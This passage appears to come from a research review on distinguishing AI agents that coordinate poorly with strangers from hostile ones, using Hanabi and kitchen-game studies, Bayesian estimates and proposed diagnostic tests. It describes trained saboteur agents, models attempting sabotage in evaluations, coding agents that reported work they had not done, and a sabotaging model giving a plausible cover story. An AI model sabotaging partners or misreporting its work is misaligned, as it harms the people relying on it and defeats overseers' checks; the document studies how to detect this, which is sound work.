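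The argument also assumes that few agents do badly with outsiders unless they are hostile. This is false in Hanabi, where learning agents from separate training runs often score close to zero together, as *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) also found. Agents that follow hand-written rules lose points too. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) collects published scores for several of them. Piers scored 17.3 with a copy of itself and 11.2 with other agents, while MirrorSituational fell from 20.1 to 12.4. The studies behind these scores used different conditions, so the comparison is rough, but a sceptic can check such an agent's rules for one about harming strangers. Another agent, Intentional AI, scored slightly lower with its copy (12.6) than with others (13.8), and hostility is not a plausible explanation for that difference.

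### How much a low score should change your mind

Suppose that 5% of agents are hostile, that 95% of hostile agents score badly with strangers, and that 80% of the rest do too. The figures are only illustrative. Out of 2,000 agents, 100 are hostile, and 95 of those score badly. So do 1,520 of the 1,900 agents that aren't hostile. The probability that an agent with a low score is hostile is then

95 / (95 + 1,520) ≈ 6%.

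The low score has raised the probability by only about one percentage point. Now suppose that an observer sees an agent give up some of its own reward to make a stranger worse off, and that 50% of hostile agents would do this but only 1% of the others. That gives 50 hostile agents and 19 others, so the probability is

50 / (50 + 19) ≈ 72%.

Low scores are about 1.2 times as common among hostile agents as among the rest, while costly harm is 50 times as common. This ratio determines how much each kind of evidence should change a reader's estimate that an agent is hostile, whatever that estimate was before. If half of all agents were hostile, which might be a sensible starting point for agents trained with an inverted reward, a low score would raise the probability of hostility only from 50% to 54%.

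The 80% figure depends on the game. In the Cramped Room kitchen, the self-play agents that Gessler and colleagues trained scored almost as well after they swapped partners. If only 5% of harmless agents scored badly there, a low score would raise the probability of hostility from 5% to 50%. Low scores will therefore become stronger evidence of hostility as developers get better at training agents to work with strangers.

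The 1% figure also needs checking, because even ordinary Hanabi agents play a card they could know to be unplayable about once in 18 games. If 6% of harmless agents did this in the games an observer watched, and the other figures stayed the same, one such play would raise the probability that the agent is hostile to about 30%. The observer would need to see repeated plays of this kind to draw a firm conclusion.

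### Why the mistake is easy to make

Blocking and refusal look deliberate, especially when the agent is clearly competent. An account of the Hanabi study by MIT Lincoln Laboratory describes a participant who found the rule-based partner dumb but workable, and thought the learned partner understood the rules but made moves that didn't fit with a team's. A partner that knows the game seems able to help if it wants to, so people can easily mistake its failure for a choice. People also infer a lot from good play. One person who cooked with the most successful agent in the study by Sarkar and colleagues said it adapted "like he can see into the future".

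Sabotage is similarly hard to identify. Gu and colleagues count blocking and withholding resources as sabotage, but both can be part of ordinary competitive play. Their reviewers often remarked that it was unclear how well the behaviour they were looking for could be distinguished from normal play. Ten sabotage scenarios also had a matched version without the changes meant to provoke sabotage. Models attempted sabotage 16 percentage points more often in the provoking versions than in the matched ones. The rate across all sabotage scenarios was 43%, so if these ten were typical, the evaluators would have found attempted sabotage in about 27% of the matched games.

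Familiarity and group membership also tend to vary together. An agent's training partners are both familiar and members of its group, while a human player is both a stranger and an outsider. If the agent scores lower with the human, the scores alone can't show whether unfamiliarity or group membership caused the difference.

A single score also doesn't separate the harm an agent does from the help it fails to give. Suppose an agent scores 240 points with its copy and 60 with a stranger, a gap of 180. If the stranger would have scored 100 while the agent stood still out of the way, the agent's actions lowered the score by 40 points, and the other 140 points of the gap are help it didn't give. If the stranger would have scored only 20, the agent's actions raised the score by 40 points and did no harm overall.

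### How people describe a bad partner

In the Hanabi experiment, Siu and colleagues had 29 people play three games with SmartBot, the best rule-based agent at the time, and three with an agent trained by Other-Play. The participants didn't know which was which. Scores didn't differ significantly between the two agents, but people strongly preferred SmartBot. They also trusted it more, found it more reliable and felt they understood it better.

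The score had little to do with these opinions. One participant scored a total of 70 points with the Other-Play agent and 35 with SmartBot, but still gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Across all the games, the score was only weakly correlated with how well people thought the team was playing, and not significantly correlated with how well they thought the agent was playing. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) reports a larger Hanabi experiment, with 241 people, in which the score was again only a weak predictor of how people rated their partners.

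Clashing conventions explain part of the players' dislike of the Other-Play agent. SmartBot uses common human conventions, whereas Other-Play agents can still have private ones. Experienced players would be the most likely to notice the difference, and they rated the Other-Play agent much lower than SmartBot on teamwork and comfort, while novices rated the two about the same.

When the agent ignored several hints, one participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Another said, "I hate working with this thing", and one told the researchers that the agent's bad play had given them a headache. These participants found the agent exasperating, but they didn't accuse it of malice. The survey questions didn't cover malice either; they were about whether the agent was reliable, whether people trusted it, and whether it understood their intentions. *Measuring Successful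 Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops scales for how cooperative a partner seems, based partly on 94 people who played Hanabi with a human and two artificial agents. But people might rate a partner low on cooperativity either because they thought it useless or because they thought it hostile.

Strange moves especially damaged people's trust in the Hanabi agent. Lincoln Laboratory contrasts this with a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that commentators first took for a mistake and later called genius. People may admire such a move in an opponent, but a teammate has to respond to it without knowing its purpose. Ross Allen, one of the researchers, suggests that people would trust the Hanabi agent more if it could explain its moves, even if its decisions stayed the same. If he is right, people's opinion of an agent can change greatly without any change in how it treats them.

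### A good score without much cooperation

A high score can also mislead, because a team may do well while its members barely work together. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) measured cooperation in the kitchen game by counting useful hand-overs. A hand-over happens when one cook's action makes the other's possible, as when one puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. It counts as useful if the item contributes to a finished soup and the cooks weren't just passing it back and forth.

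The study tested four kinds of agent with 36 people. The agents were trained using Fictitious Co-Play, COLE, MEP or HSP, all of which train an agent with a varied set of partners. The table gives averages per game. "Offers ignored" is the share of items the human put within reach that the agent didn't use.

| Agent | Counter Circuit: points | Useful hand-overs | Offers ignored | Forced Coordination: points | Useful hand-overs | Offers ignored |
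|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

In Counter Circuit, where one cook can make soup alone, MEP had the second-highest score and the fewest useful hand-overs. In Forced Coordination, points and hand-overs rise together. The kitchen's layout makes this almost inevitable, though Biswas and colleagues treat it as a correlation. Each soup is worth 20 points and requires four hand-overs, because three onions and a plate must cross the counter. All four agents score almost exactly 5 points per hand-over, compared with 23 to 54 in Counter Circuit.

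An agent that ignores 98% of what someone offers looks as though it is snubbing them, but the agents in Counter Circuit had more likely learned to fetch their own onions and had little practice at taking them from a partner. Agents trained by the same methods used most of what people offered in Forced Coordination, where they had no other way to get onions. If they had been refusing help from outsiders as such, they should have refused it there too. The measure also counts anything within reach as an offer, so some of the ignored items may just have been things the human had put down.

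Biswas and colleagues also tried a scripted partner in Counter Circuit that helped only by putting onions on the counter. The agents ignored between 76% and 100% of the onions, and HSP and Fictitious Co-Play never served a soup in 20 games. A human partner would probably have given up and cooked alone, which would have raised the score and hidden the agents' failure to use the onions.

### How often people make the mistake

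There is only weak evidence that people commonly mistake poor coordination for hostility. There are isolated cases, such as the *Overcooked* player quoted earlier who felt that a partner was doing things against them. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), people collected targets alongside coloured bots, and one wrote that a bot "felt like it was competing against me" because it changed direction to chase the circles worth the most points. This is the closest to an accusation of hostility, but competing for points is different from wanting someone else to lose them.

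A language model made a clearer mistake in one of the games that Gu and colleagues generated, where players chose berths on a grid. The model misread the number of players in each berth as a payoff and concluded that an ally had defected, when another player had simply entered the same berth. It then kept trying to recruit others based on this supposed betrayal. So agents can also mistake other agents' behavior for hostility, and might treat an innocent agent worse as a result.

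Some studies suggest that people are fairly slow to blame an AI teammate. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), participants played a group game, some with a teammate labelled as AI. They generally found their teammates fair and cooperative, and most said they wouldn't blame the AI for failures. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four studies (1,801 people in total) about harmful mistakes where it was unclear which of two teammates was responsible. People held a human more responsible when that human's teammate was an AI than when it was another person, even when they imagined themselves in the human's place.

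Both studies count against the idea that people readily see malice in a machine, although neither is about agents that fail with strangers, and blaming someone for a mistake is different from thinking them hostile. The risk of mistaking a low score for hostility may be greater for an evaluator who has only a table of scores and never watches the games, because they won't see the agent stuck in a corner with an onion.

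### Observations that separate the explanations

Comparing an agent with a do-nothing baseline separates harm from missing help, but it doesn't reliably identify hostility. A clumsy agent can fall below the baseline by blocking a corridor or sending a misleading signal, while a saboteur that stops working may score exactly at the baseline. Doing worse than a player who makes random moves wouldn't prove hostility either, because an agent that consistently misreads hints can lose lives faster than one that guesses.

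Another test keeps the situation fixed and changes only the cue to the partner's identity, such as a group name or the plate in the cooks' handshake. But the agent might freeze because the changed cue is unfamiliar, for example if it has never seen a plate there. A fairer comparison would also put a plate somewhere equally odd but unrelated to the handshake. If the agent reacts only to the plate in the handshake position, confusion is a poor explanation. This test also can't separate hostility from favouritism, since an agent that favours its own group will respond to the cue too.

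To separate the effects of familiarity and group membership, an experimenter needs to test both familiar partners and strangers from the agent's own group and from another group. Suppose a cook trains with some partners in red hats, like its own, and others in blue hats, then meets strangers in both colours. If it does well with every familiar partner and badly with every stranger, hat colour doesn't matter and the cook probably relies on conventions. If it does badly with partners in blue hats, even familiar ones, the label matters. But training with blue-hatted partners may teach the cook that they are good to work with, removing the bias the experimenter was looking for. Experiments with language models avoid this problem because a prompt can supply both the label and the history. Chen's use of new aliases, for instance, removed what agents knew about individuals without retraining.

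One test lets the agent harm the stranger by giving up some of its own reward. The experimenter should also offer an action that loses the agent just as much reward but harms nobody, because an agent that doesn't understand the options may choose either. The test works less well for agents trained by reinforcement learning. If the harmful action is new, their response to it may be arbitrary, and if they practise with it, the lost reward will teach them to avoid it. For these agents, it is better to use a game that included such an action throughout training, like stepping off the line in Balance Beam. The experimenter can describe a new option to a language model, but labelling a button "sabotage" may itself prompt the model to press it. Refusal is also weak evidence of goodwill, because the harmful action may just have required the agent to give up too much reward.

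Finally, the experimenter can teach the partner the agent's convention, which should raise a convention-bound agent's score. As with relabelling, a saboteur's score may also rise if the partner learns its handshake, so the experimenter should teach everything except the opening moves.

Rising scores are not enough to show that people have learned a particular agent's habits. In their Hanabi experiment, Siu and colleagues found that scores rose significantly from the first set of three games to the second, and they interpret this as people adapting. But each person played with a different agent in the second set, so most of what they learned must have been about the game or their own play. Within a set, where people could have been learning one agent's habits, the improvement just missed statistical significance.

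### Applying the tests to four agents

The table shows what to expect from four simplified agents. The saboteur uses a handshake and actively spoils the game when a partner fails the handshake. The favouritist gives extra help to its own group and is indifferent to everyone else. The punisher, like the bargaining agents described earlier, penalises anyone who breaks its norm, even when this lowers its own score.

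| Test | Convention-bound agent | Saboteur | Favouritist | Punisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger's result compared with the do-nothing baseline | Above or below | Below | At or above | Usually below after a breach |
| Change only the identity cue | No change | Starts or stops doing harm | Gives more or less help | No change |
| Vary familiarity and label separately | Does well with familiar partners | Does well with anyone who knows the handshake | Helps anyone with its own label | Depends on what the partner does |
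| Offer harm at a price | Declines | Accepts with strangers | Declines | Accepts after a breach, whoever committed it |
| Partner learns the convention | Does better | Does better only if the handshake is included | Still gives outsiders less | Stops punishing if the partner now follows the norm |

The baseline test is the least useful on its own, since three of the four agents can leave a stranger worse off. Testing whether an agent responds to the identity cue and whether it will accept a loss to harm someone can, in principle, distinguish all four. The convention-bound agent does neither. The punisher ignores the cue but will accept a loss to harm someone who has broken its norm. The favouritist and the saboteur both respond to the cue, but only the saboteur will accept a loss to do harm.

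Real agents may be both hostile to strangers and bad at coordinating with them. An agent could rely on a private convention and also punish anyone who departs from it, so a stranger would lose points through the misunderstanding and then through the punishment. Teaching the stranger the convention would remove both losses, so an experimenter who ran only that test would miss the punishment.

### Excusing real harm

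Someone who has learned not to treat low scores as evidence of hostility may make the opposite error and dismiss real sabotage as miscoordination. The Hanabi saboteurs that Cui and colleagues trained scored much as ordinary self-play agents often do, both with their own copies and with other partners. A reviewer who knew how often conventions clash would have had good reason to excuse the saboteurs until someone counted the unplayable cards they played.

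Almost any bad move could be a signal in some convention, so saying that an agent "has a different convention" is too easy an excuse unless we also name the convention and predict which partners the agent will do well with. Of two agents that Cui and colleagues trained, the one with an unusual convention still did well with some strangers, while the saboteur did badly with every stranger it met. A different convention also cannot excuse moves that no convention could make sensible, such as stepping off the line in Balance Beam.

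An agent that passes a test can still be hostile. In the example with 2,000 agents, half of the 100 hostile agents never do anything costly and harmful while someone is watching. Of the 1,931 agents that pass, 50 are hostile, so passing lowers the probability that an agent is hostile only from 5% to about 2.6%. A good team score is also weak evidence, because a strong human can make up for a partner that contributes nothing or does moderate damage.

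Explanations could make this error more likely. Allen suggests that an agent should explain its moves, which is sensible when its play is sound but strange. But a language model that had sabotaged a task could also describe a plausible misunderstanding, and people might then trust it more. As with the coding agents that reported work they hadn't done, it's safer to check the explanation against what the agent does next.

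Harm needs attention even when the agent isn't hostile. If an AI cook keeps serving the wrong soup, the person who has to work with it loses as much as if it were doing so deliberately. Miscoordination calls for a different repair than hostility does, but it doesn't justify leaving the agent in use.

A 6% chance of hostility is too low to justify calling an agent hostile, but it may be high enough to justify testing it. If a test would reliably show whether the agent is hostile, it is worth running whenever the loss from missing a hostile agent would be more than about 17 times the expense of the test. The loss would almost certainly be that large for an agent that can delete a stranger's files, but probably not for a cook in a video game.
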